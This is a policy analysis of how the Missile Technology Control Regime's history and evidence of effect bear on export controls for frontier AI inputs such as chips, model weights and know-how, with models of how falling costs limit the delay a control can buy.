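# Controlling the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities as Their Cost Falls: Evidence from Missile Export Controls

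## What supplier regimes control and how their effect is judged

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends listed goods, software or know-how abroad. If several states make the same technology, one state's refusal to export it achieves little, because the buyer can go to another seller. In a supplier regime, states that make a technology agree to coordinate what they refuse to export. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counts four such regimes: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (1975), the Australia Group (1985) for goods usable in chemical and biological weapons, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR, 1987), and the Wassenaar Arrangement (1996) for conventional arms. All four also cover dual-use items, which are civilian goods with military uses. The regimes are informal groups that decide by consensus, and many states outside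 them use their control lists as a reference.

Governments now face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence. The most capable models, called frontier models, may help people with dangerous tasks such as designing a pathogen or writing a sophisticated computer virus, and governments have begun to restrict the inputs used to build them. Since 2018, for example, the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China. But the cost of reproducing any given AI capability falls quickly, so a restriction weakens even if the policy stays the same. Missile export controls faced this problem earlier. Suppliers have coordinated them for almost four decades, during which many missile parts, especially for guidance, became cheaper and more widely sold.

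### How the Missile Technology Control Regime works

Several missile and rocket programmes alarmed Washington in the late 1970s. South Korea, Taiwan and Libya carried out missile tests between 1978 and 1980, Iraq tried to buy rocket stages from Italy in 1979, and India launched a satellite with its own rocket in 1980. Tom Karako recounts these events in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a think-tank brief arguing for looser rules towards US allies. In November 1982 the Reagan administration made it US policy to hinder the spread of missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons. Formal talks with France, West Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom followed in 1983, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. Canada and Japan joined later, and the seven countries reached an interim agreement in 1985. They announced the regime on 16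 April 1987. The White House (1987) stressed that common rules would keep any of the seven from gaining or losing commercially. The risk of such gains and losses had been an obstacle because companies from these countries competed for the same customers.

The regime consists of a short set of Guidelines and a long technical list called the Annex, which has two parts. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry a payload of at least 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines, re-entry vehicles and guidance sets. It also includes space launchers and research rockets, since a rocket that lifts a satellite can also carry a warhead. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" to everything in this category, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. They may make rare exceptions, but the exporting government must obtain binding assurances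 from the recipient government and take responsibility for how the recipient uses the item.

MTCR members may not export production facilities for Category I items, which the MTCR's website describes as the only absolute prohibition in the Guidelines. The reason is that exporting a missile factory, unlike exporting a missile, creates a new supplier.

Category II is much longer and holds mostly dual-use parts, materials and equipment, such as propellant ingredients, navigation instruments, test stands and ball bearings of a certain size and precision. It also includes complete missiles and drones that reach 300 km with a payload below 500 kg. Members judge these exports case by case. If they conclude that the buyer intends to use an item to deliver weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial also applies.

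The scope of the rules has widened twice. The original text, the U.S. Government's *Missile Technology Control Regime* (1987), covered only the delivery of nuclear weapons. In the early 1990s the members added chemical and biological weapons. Ozga (1994) regarded this as a substantial tightening of the written rules, because such warheads fit on small rockets well below the thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. In 2003 the members added a "catch-all" rule, which requires exporters to get a licence even for an unlisted item if the authorities have told them it may be meant for delivering any of these weapons.

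When one member of the regime refuses to export a listed item, it notifies the others so that a competitor does not simply take the order. According to the MTCR, the "no-undercut" rule then requires the others to consult the refusing member before considering such a sale. BIS's *Missile Technology FAQs*, from the US Commerce Department office that issues export licences, gives the same account and adds that the rule does not cover catch-all refusals. A member that consults and then sells therefore keeps to the letter of the rule. Commentators often overstate the rule; CSIS, for example, presents it as a promise by all members to refuse whatever any one of them has refused. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* cites a 2002 finding by the US Government Accountability Office that 65 per cent of members were not reporting their refusals on time, and it describes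 slow or missing reports as a continuing problem.

The MTCR does not legally bind its members. It has no secretariat, no inspectors and no procedure for dealing with a member that breaks the rules. Each government writes the Guidelines and the Annex into its own law, decides on each licence itself and prosecutes its own smugglers. The United States backs its controls with a sanctions law, while most other members, according to NTI, take a more low-profile approach. The regime's strictness in practice therefore depends on the least careful licensing office among the members whose exports are worth buying.

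Membership has grown from seven states to 35. Most newcomers joined between 1990 and 1998, including Russia in 1995, and only South Korea, Bulgaria and India have joined since. Admitting a member or changing the list requires the consent of all existing members. SIPRI reports that Russia has been using this rule to block additions to the lists of the three regimes it belongs to, although SIPRI's 2026 yearbook records small updates in 2025. China has agreed to apply the Guidelines, but its application for membership stalled because members had doubts about its export record. It remains the most important potential outside supplier, meaning a producer that can sell what members refuse to sell and either does not belong to the regime or does not follow its rules. In 1988, a year after the regime began, China sold Saudi Arabia some tens of missiles with a range of about 3,000 km.

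### Where the thresholds came from

The figures of 500 kg and 300 km date from a meeting of a US Defense Department working group on 3 June 1983, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (Speier 1995). Richard Speier was a Pentagon official who helped design and negotiate the regime. In the study's introduction, a former State Department official warns that Speier dislikes the department. This bias probably affects who gets the credit more than it affects the account of the numbers' origin, which Speier traces to particular people and places in a passage that CSIS reprints.

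The payload figure came from a staff member of Z Division, the nuclear non-proliferation group at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory. The staff member estimated that the lightest nuclear warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build in the medium term would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kg. The group based the range figure on a map of Korea, the most compact theatre to which it expected such missiles to spread. A planner there would want to place launchers well behind the demilitarised zone and hit targets well beyond it, which required a range of about 300 km.

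The group chose a third figure for accuracy, a circular error probable (CEP) of 10 km. The CEP is the radius of a circle around the target within which half of the payloads land. Ten kilometres was roughly the smallest error that would significantly reduce the damage from a 20-kiloton weapon (somewhat larger than the Hiroshima bomb) aimed at a spread-out city. The group then proposed to ban the export of complete missiles and factories, and possibly of major subsystems. A country without these would have to assemble its missile from small pieces, which the group expected to be difficult.

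Payload and range became the test for complete systems. Accuracy remained a criterion only for guidance sets, which fall under Category I if they achieve a circular error probable (CEP) of 3.33 per cent of the range or better. That is 10 km at a range of 300 km and about 33 km at 1,000 km. Licensing officers must also allow for the trade-off between range and payload, since a rocket advertised as carrying 800 kg for 250 km may be able to carry 500 kg beyond the 300 km threshold.

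All three numbers reflect what it takes to destroy a city with a crude nuclear weapon, not how hard the missile is to build. In the terms used for AI, the threshold marks a fixed capability, meaning a set level of performance rather than the best available at the time. In 1987 the Soviet Scud was the only widespread ballistic missile above the threshold, so the threshold covered only a small number of transactions. Engineering has since advanced, but the March 2024 control list, MTCR (2024), still contains the same limits of 500 kg, 300 km and 10 km. A US official complained in New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* that the payload and range benchmark "has not fared well", and in September 2025 the State Department stopped treating certain drones as missiles under that benchmark.

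### The three AI inputs

Compute is the processing power that physical chips provide for training and running AI models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, housed in large data centres that use a great deal of electricity. A chip cannot be copied like a file, and two users cannot have the same processing time at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as the easiest AI input to govern, for these reasons and because so few companies supply it. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The American company NVIDIA had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chip designs, according to figures the paper cites from 2021 to 2023. Compute is the AI input most like a rocket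 engine or a gyroscope, but it can also be rented, so a developer can train a model on chips in another country without any chip crossing a border.

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place. The first supplier is the developer that paid for the training, and Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations at the frontier in the tens. Anyone who obtains a copy can then supply others. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall these open-weight models. Hackers or employees may steal weights that a developer keeps private. A developer can also acquire part of another model's ability without its weights by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called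 distillation.

Algorithmic know-how is knowledge of how to train and run models well. Some of it is written down in papers, code and internal documents, which can be copied as easily as weights. The US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. The rest of this know-how is practical skill, which is also intangible but harder to copy. It spreads when people teach one another or change employers. Universities, companies and individual researchers all supply know-how, so it has no dominant supplier comparable to TSMC or ASML. Sastry and colleagues, however, expected leading companies to disclose less about their methods, and contrasted what OpenAI published about GPT-2 in 2019 with what it published about GPT-4 in 2023.

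Missile controls have covered intangible goods from the beginning. The MTCR list defines "technology" as technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and algorithms, and technical assistance, such as training, skills and working knowledge. It exempts basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain", meaning software or technology available without restrictions on its further spread. An AI control on the same pattern would cover a company's private training methods and unpublished weights, but not a published paper and probably not an open-weight model.

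### What "slowed proliferation" can mean

Writers who assess supplier regimes often use verbs such as "hinder" or "stem", which can refer to at least four different effects.

One effect is that fewer actors ever obtain the capability. This is the simplest effect to count but also the crudest, because a count of holders treats very different capabilities as equal. Apart from the nine states with nuclear weapons, NTI names six that have missiles or satellite launchers of substantial range: Iran, Japan, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan and Ukraine. Japan is included for its satellite launch rockets, and Saudi Arabia for missiles it bought complete from China, which is very different from being able to make more of them.

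Controls may instead delay when actors obtain the capability. The delay is T₁ − T₀, where T₁ is the date at which a programme reaches a fixed capability under the control and T₀ is the date at which it would have reached it without the control. A regime that does not reduce the number of eventual holders can still give its members ten years to prepare. Delay is the most important measure for AI, because falling costs make it unlikely that any control will permanently keep a fixed capability from a determined state.

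Export controls can also lower a missile's quality without delaying the programme. Engineers who cannot buy a part may have to use a substitute, leaving the missile with a smaller payload, worse accuracy or frequent failures in flight. Whether this reduces the threat depends on the weapon's purpose, since an error of several kilometres would ruin an attack on a runway but make little difference to a nuclear attack on a city.

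The control may also raise the programme's cost, because the government has to pay smugglers and front companies or build its own plant to make what it could have bought abroad. A rich government may pay the extra cost and lose no time, but a poor one may have to stretch its schedule or give up, so that the higher cost leads to a delay or to one fewer country with the capability. CSIS credits the MTCR with raising costs, slowing progress and, in a few cases, helping to roll programmes back. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence.

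### The counterfactual problem

T₀ is never in the historical record, because the suppliers did in fact refuse. T₁ may be recorded, but not if the programme stopped altogether. Any claim about a regime's effect therefore rests on an estimate, stated or not, of what would have happened without it.

The Arms Control Association lists eight states whose ballistic missile programmes the MTCR "is credited with hindering": Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iraq, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Syria. It does not set out how these programmes would have gone without the regime, and other factors affected several of them. South Korea agreed with the United States to limit its missiles to a range of 180 km in 1979, eight years before the regime existed. After Iraq lost a war in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered the destruction of its missiles with a range above 150 km. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa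 and South Korea all later joined the MTCR. A government that ends a missile programme in order to join, or to improve its relations with Washington, may be responding to the regime, but not to a shortage of parts. This matters for AI because restricting the supply of chips is a different policy from making membership of a regime attractive.

Comparing programmes that were refused exports with programmes that were not can also mislead, because regimes select which programmes to refuse. The Guidelines, reprinted in the US government's handbook to the Annex (MTCR, 2017), require members to weigh the recipient's capabilities and objectives and how much the export would contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction. Refusals therefore fall most heavily on the programmes that cause most concern, which tend to have the most money and political backing. Suppose such a programme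 would have taken eight years without controls and takes eleven with them, while a less committed programme in a neighbouring state, which faces no refusals because it worries no supplier, takes fourteen. Controls delayed the first programme by three years, but a comparison of the two would make refusal appear to speed a programme up by three years.

Evaluations can also overestimate the effect of the controls. Members may press hardest where they expect to succeed, such as on a government that depends on Western parts or needs Western loans. Some of those programmes were probably weak enough to have failed on their own, and counting them as successes exaggerates the controls' effect. Because members keep their deliberations confidential, outsiders don't know how they chose their cases and cannot tell which error is larger. There is also no record of the orders that buyers never placed because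 they expected a refusal.

Evidence from inside a programme avoids some of these difficulties. It may show that engineers waited two years for a particular alloy, bought the part elsewhere within a month, or redesigned the missile and lost accuracy. With enough such detail, analysts can identify the binding input, which is the part, material or skill whose absence holds the programme back. Refusing to supply anything else may raise the programme's costs, but it does not change when the missile flies.

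## How falling cost limits the delay a control can buy

The delay that a control buys depends on how much it raises the cost of a capability and on how fast that cost is falling anyway. Suppose a fixed capability costs C₀ when a developer first demonstrates it, and the cost of reproducing it then falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the capability costs C₀/rᵗ. An actor with a budget of B can afford it as soon as this figure drops to B, which takes

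t = ln(C₀/B) / ln(r) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose that a control multiplies the actor's cost by k, for instance because the actor has to pay smugglers or make do with worse hardware. The starting cost becomes kC₀, and the wait grows by

ln(k) / ln(r) years.

This extra wait is the delay, T₁ − T₀, under the simplest assumptions. The table gives the delay for a capability that initially costs $100 million, an actor with $1 million, and a control that makes the capability ten times as expensive.

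| Cost-decline factor (r) | Wait without the control | Delay added by the control | Cost increase needed to add ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 25.3 years | 12.6 years | 6 times |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years | 59,000 times |
| 10 | 2.0 years | 1.0 year | 10 billion times |

The added delay does not depend on the capability's initial cost. At r = 3, a control that raises the cost tenfold adds 2.1 years of delay whether the capability first cost $100 million or $10 billion. An expensive capability takes longer to reach poor actors, but they would have waited most of that time without any control. A government that credited its control with the whole 6.3 years in the middle row would overstate the effect threefold.

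The delay grows only with the logarithm of k, so raising the cost a hundredfold instead of tenfold only doubles it. Some actors lose less time than the formula suggests. If a control raises the price of a $100 million capability tenfold, an actor with $1 billion can still buy it immediately, and one with $300 million waits 1.1 years. Growing budgets also shorten the delay. If the poor actor's budget doubles every year while r is 3, the same control adds 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

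### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that money can buy whatever the actor lacks, but a control may limit the quantity available at any price. Cheaper chips do not help an actor that cannot buy more of them, but better algorithms do, because they reduce the number of chips needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that takes 10,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train in 2022. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, the same model takes only about 1,000 chips in 2024. An actor limited to 1,000 chips could therefore train the model about two years later than one that had 10,000 in 2022, and an actor limited to 100 could train it about four years later. An actor with no chips, or with nobody who knows how to use them, can never train it, however far the cost falls.

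Model weights can be copied freely, and an actor that obtains them immediately faces only the cost of running the model, not the cost of training it. A control on training then no longer delays that actor.

The control may also change r. In the example with r = 3, the actor waits 4.2 years without the control and 6.3 years with it. If the loss of chips also slows the actor's efficiency gains to a factor of 2.5 a year, the wait becomes 7.5 years, and the control has added 3.3 years. If the shortage instead leads the actor's engineers to economise and r rises to 4, the control adds only 0.8 years. In both cases the added delay now depends on the initial cost, because the changed rate applies to the whole gap between C₀ and B.

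Some evidence suggests that a shortage of compute would slow efficiency gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress comes from a few changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, describes one of the paper's comparisons. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10¹⁵ calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. An actor limited to small training runs would miss part of such a gain. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ calculations and the paper extrapolates to 10²³, so nobody has measured the effect at the scale that matters for export controls.

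### How fast AI costs are falling

Estimates of r for AI refer to different quantities. Algorithmic efficiency measures how many calculations it takes to train a model to a given level. Training cost also depends on the price of each calculation, so it falls faster than the number of calculations when hardware gets cheaper. The inference price is what a user pays to run a finished model, and it matters most to an actor that already has the weights or can rent access.

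The standard estimate for algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance in pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, halved every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months. These figures correspond to an r of about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise cites a 2024 estimate of 2 to 6.

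Newer estimates are mostly higher and even less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line wherever it finds at least three models that reach the same estimated capability with less and less compute. The yearly reductions in compute range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI safety organisation MIRI, applies a similar method to models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The median across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement is about 60-fold. For the following year, the author forecasts 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the MIRI piece considers the result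 an overestimate but thinks threefold is too low, because studies of pretraining leave out distillation and post-training.

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold a year for all training compute, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Epoch says the interval is so wide partly because developers often keep their training compute secret and models soon reach the top of any benchmark, which leaves few data points for a long trend. Some trend lines fitted to a handful of AI models imply absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Statistical models avoid this but need strong assumptions. One assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time, and a critic has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that model implies.

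The source of the gains also matters. Epoch AI attributes much of the improvement to better training data, including data that other models generate. In an early case of distillation, the small model DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. An actor needs access to a stronger model to use this method, so its own r may be much lower if developers can prevent distillation. Estimates of r can also go out of date quickly, particularly if AI systems speed up AI research.

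Researchers can estimate how fast training cost falls by combining algorithmic gains with hardware prices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improves about 1.3-fold a year and algorithms about threefold, so cost falls by a factor r of 3.9 a year. Older prices are consistent with this. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year. If Epoch AI's tenfold figure for algorithms is right, training cost now falls about 13-fold a year.

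Inference prices are easier to observe because companies publish them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark. It then estimated how fast this cost fell for models with the same score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering used only 13 data points, and its interval, from 0.7 to 32, includes no fall at all.

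Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold yearly decline to better algorithms. To get this figure, they subtracted the effect of cheaper hardware and used open-weight models, which leave little room for profit margins because any company can host them. Their overall estimates are well below an earlier Epoch AI finding of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. That finding used the price per token, a short piece of text, so it did not account for the much longer answers that newer reasoning models write.

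| Quantity | Estimate of r (range) | Delay from a tenfold cost increase |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, Ho and colleagues | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | 2.3 years (1.2–4.0) |
| Training compute, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 (2–400) | 1.0 year (0.4–3.3) |
| Training compute, Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | 1.0 year (0.6–3.3) |
| Training compute, MIRI | 16–60 | 0.6–0.8 years |
| Training cost, hardware and algorithms combined | 3.9 | 1.7 years |
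| Inference price, science questions, Gundlach and colleagues | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 1.4 years (0.9–2.6) |
| Inference price, mathematics, Gundlach and colleagues | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 0.9 years (0.7–1.4) |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, since some are confidence intervals and others show the spread between capability levels. Most central estimates of the delay from a tenfold cost increase still fall between about seven months and two years. If only hardware were improving, the same control would add almost nine years. A government that needs three years to prepare for a capability would risk running out of time if it relied on such a control alone.

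Prices also fall fastest for the best models. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest-scoring group. At those rates, a control that raised the cost of running a model tenfold would delay the least advanced capabilities by over four years, but would delay the most advanced, the ones governments mainly want to restrict, by about eight months.

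### How a capability spreads while the leaders stay ahead

Falling costs do not by themselves let poorer developers catch up with richer ones. Pilz and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an investment of i dollars yields a performance of

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)).

The function fₕ converts dollars into calculations and improves as hardware gets cheaper. The function fₐ converts calculations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. An improvement in either function reduces the investment needed for a given performance, which the paper calls the access effect, and raises the performance that a given investment can buy, which it calls the performance effect.

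In the paper's example, a large investor is the first to train a model with "Capability X". A company with a moderate budget does so later, and an individual later still. But by the time the individual has Capability X, the large investor's models are far better, because the investor has benefited from the same improvements. With constant budgets of $100 million and $1 million and an r of 3, the poorer developer stays 4.2 years behind.

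In practice, leading developers' budgets have grown. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, roughly twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. If a leader's spending grows 3.6-fold a year and r is 3.9, the time a developer with a fixed budget needs to match the leader's newest capabilities grows by almost a year every year. Leaders can also keep their best methods secret, which gives them a higher r than everyone else.

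Lower costs may even encourage leaders to spend more. Epoch AI argued this in an essay about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute used for comparable models. If better algorithms make a large training run more productive, a developer has more reason to pay for one. Spending on AI compute has risen more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress, though this shows only that the two can rise together. The essay also gives a counterexample from the wider computer industry, where hardware kept getting cheaper but spending fell as a share of the US economy after 2000, perhaps because most customers already had what they needed.

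Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will shrink even if they keep spending more, because compute has diminishing returns. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's brief on the paper, *AI* (2026), describes their comparison of two developers that each start with $1,000. One increases its spending 3.6-fold every year. The other, the "meek" developer, never spends more than $1,000 on a model but benefits from the same improvements in hardware and algorithms. They measure performance by loss, which is a model's error in predicting text.

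The part of the loss that more training can remove falls as a power of compute, A·C⁻ᵅ. If shared improvements multiply the compute that a dollar effectively buys by s each year, and the leader's spending grows by a factor of g, the gap between the two developers after t years is

ΔL = A[(sᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ − ((gs)ᵗC₀)⁻ᵅ],

where C₀ here stands for the compute with which both developers start. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap has to close eventually, but it widens first. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute, which makes α about 0.15. With s = 3.9 and g = 3.6, the gap peaks after a little over three years at about 24 per cent of the initial loss, and after ten years it is still about 11 per cent. A government cannot count on the gap closing quickly, nor on it staying open.

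A smaller gap in loss means that developers have become nearly equal for some uses of their models but not for others. Fogelson and colleagues, three of whom made the original argument, prove that the performance gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, an extremely slow rate. The length of the software tasks that a model can complete grows much faster, so leaders can extend their advantage on this measure indefinitely.

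Measuring the same skill differently can reverse the conclusion. Chess programs can keep getting better against one another, but a cheap smartphone already beats the world champion, so a stronger program would make little difference to someone who only wants to beat humans. Fogelson and colleagues think some dangerous capabilities work the same way. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, further improvement may add little to the harm. Other dangers have no obvious limit or depend on the opponent, such as the number of computer systems an attacker can break into or how well the attack adapts to defenders. The paper concludes that compute controls can preserve an advantage in these other capabilities for a long time, but can only delay the spread of a capability with a fixed threshold.

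The dispute about whether the leaders stay ahead is therefore only partly relevant to governments that want to stop a particular capability from spreading. A missile that reaches the MTCR's threshold is likewise dangerous however much better American or Russian missiles have become. The leaders' advantage matters mainly for defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their better models to find and repair software vulnerabilities before others use weaker models to exploit them. They doubt that this would work as well in biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design.

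### From one actor to many

The delay formula describes a single actor, but a regime has to deal with everyone who might want the capability. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the American think tank RAND in August 2026, offers a framework in which each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. Actors for whom the two are nearly equal are at the adoption margin, where a small change in cost can alter their decision. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing work mainly on these actors, and do little to deter one that values the capability far above its cost.

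As costs fall, more actors find the capability worth pursuing, and private demand increasingly exceeds the access the regime will tolerate. The authorities have to manage this gap, which is work Sytsma calls the enforcement burden. The regime may eventually be unable to sustain that burden, even if the rules and the quality of enforcement stay the same. Failure is not inevitable in the framework, because it requires several conditions to hold at once and policy can influence some of them.

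An invented example shows why the cost of enforcement matters as much as the cost of the capability. Suppose ten untrusted actors initially want the capability and can pay for it, their number triples every year, and the authorities have enough staff to deal with 1,000 of them. The authorities reach their limit after 4.2 years. A control that cuts the number of actors by 90% gives them another 2.1 years. But if the workload grew only with the square root of the number of actors, the same staff would be enough for 8.4 years without that control. Sytsma therefore recommends investing in enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises, and using the time gained to prepare defences.

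Governments that regulate AI by the amount of compute a developer uses face a growing burden of this kind. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that as training becomes more efficient, governments have to lower the threshold above which a training run needs oversight, which brings in more developers. Training can also move to small groups of chips that nobody monitors. The paper predicts that compute-based governance will become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If the trend continued that far, algorithmic progress would reduce the requirement for a model that takes 10,000 chips today to one chip of the same kind in 8.4 years at r = 3, or in four years at r = 10.

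## Whether the MTCR slowed the spread of ballistic missiles

Fewer countries are trying to build long-range ballistic missiles than in 1987, when the MTCR began. It is harder to say how much of the decline the regime caused. The missile trade collapsed within a few years of the end of the Cold War and the US-led coalition's defeat of Iraq in the first Gulf War. By then, some of the main buyers were also learning to make missiles themselves.

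### How many countries have missiles

*Ballistic Missiles and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Fetter, 1991) cites a SIPRI count of 25 countries that had ballistic missiles or were trying to get them. The Federation of American Scientists reports that forecasts from about the same time put the number of missile states in 2000 at between 15 and 25, and that supporters of missile defences used these forecasts to argue their case. Neither figure is a good baseline for judging the MTCR. SIPRI counted countries that wanted missiles together with countries that had them, and the forecasts were made after the MTCR began in 1987, so the forecasters may already have allowed for the controls.

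Counts of long-range programmes show a clearer fall. *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* (Karp 2012) says that about a dozen countries were considering an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in the late 1980s, a figure from a 1993 US Defense Department report. By 2012 Karp counted four: Iran, North Korea, India and Pakistan. However, Karp was counting countries with ambitions to have an ICBM, and included Pakistan only because nobody could rule it out. By 2018, according to *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018), North Korea had demonstrated a missile that could reach at least the western United States, so at least one more country had built an ICBM even though fewer wanted one.

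Spector also surveyed who has missiles above the Category I threshold. The list overlaps with NTI's but also includes Syria, Yemen and a few owners of ageing Scuds. The great majority of countries have no such missiles, and Spector concludes that the spread of these missiles "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". But most countries never wanted them. If only about 25 had or sought ballistic missiles around 1990, well over a hundred would have gone without them whatever the export policy.

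In *The State Of The Missile Technology Control Regime*, Knox (2017) tried to measure the spread of ballistic missiles directly. This is a working paper from an undergraduate summer research programme at the University of Pennsylvania, so it should carry less weight than journal articles on the subject. Knox listed every ballistic missile that countries possessed in May 2017 and examined how missiles had spread over time, both globally and by region. Knox concludes that the MTCR slowed proliferation and restricted new missile powers to fairly basic designs, but also notes that the regime left out the Middle East, that some members undermined it, and that imported missiles helped countries start producing their own.

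A slower rate after 1987 is consistent with the regime having worked, but also with anything else that reduced the supply of missiles or the demand for them in those years. Because the inventory lists missiles held in 2017, it also omits those that countries had already destroyed, such as the Soviet-made missiles that several eastern European states scrapped. Unless other records fill the gap, the inventory understates how far missiles had spread before the regime, which would make the slowdown look smaller than it was.

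Missile capability can also grow even as the number of new proliferation cases falls. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, a network of European research institutes, reports that cases of missile proliferation have declined since 2002 while more countries have developed their own missile industries.

### What made countries acquire missiles

*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley, 2008) used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 to estimate what made a country more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. The probability rose with the number of bordering states that had them, though not by the same amount for each additional state. Norms arising from the MTCR lowered the probability, but not by enough to offset the effect of neighbours' missiles.

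Barkley found that surface-to-air missiles, which shoot down aircraft, also made countries more likely to acquire ballistic missiles. A country could still reach a rival's territory with a ballistic missile when the rival had good air defences. A country with its own air defences was also better protected against retaliation from the air. Export controls do not change either of these reasons for wanting a ballistic missile.

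The results suggest that stopping one sale can prevent others, because the buyer's neighbours then have less reason to arm. They also suggest that a refusal will often fail to stop a country from getting missiles once a neighbour has them. Saudi Arabia sought missiles after Iran began firing Scuds at Iraqi cities in 1985. The United States refused to sell it the short-range Lance, which led Saudi Arabia to buy missiles from China in 1988.

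The MTCR existed for only the last 11 of the study's 31 years. The Cold War ended during that time, so the estimated effect of the norms depends on how well the model separates it from the effect of the Cold War's end. Barkley's model also counts every purchase of a ballistic missile, but Karp writes that the MTCR's negotiators had given up on halting the spread of Soviet Scuds even before they announced the regime, because about a dozen countries already had them. The model may therefore understate the regime's effect on the more advanced missiles it was meant to stop.

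### The collapse of the missile trade

*Ballistic Trajectory* (Pollack 2011), a study of North Korea's exports, provides the best evidence on sales of complete missiles. Pollack used annual reports in which the US Congressional Research Service (CRS) estimates arms deliveries to developing countries. The CRS rounds most of its missile figures to the nearest ten and groups them into four-year periods. Pollack assigned most deliveries to a particular year by comparing successive reports.

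Suppliers delivered about 1,200 ballistic missile systems between 1987 and 2009, nearly 90 per cent of them by the end of 1993. Deliveries averaged about 150 a year through 1993 and fewer than ten a year from 1994 to 2009. North Korea supplied more than 40 per cent of the total and almost two-thirds of the systems delivered after 1993.

The CRS recorded deliveries of such missiles by only two other suppliers, China and the Soviet Union (later Russia). China has never belonged to the MTCR, and Russia joined in 1995, after the collapse. The data therefore show no sales by MTCR members before the collapse, so members cannot have caused it by refusing to sell complete missiles. If the regime contributed, it did so by influencing outside suppliers or their customers.

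China is the most plausible example of such influence. It promised in 1992 to follow the MTCR Guidelines, and Pollack records no Chinese deliveries after that year. Spector also counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11 and M-9 missiles to Pakistan among the achievements of MTCR diplomacy, but Karp writes that China supplied Pakistan with M-11s in 1992 and 1993. In 1994, 1998 and 2000 China again promised to halt missile exports, but Chinese firms kept selling missile technology to several countries.

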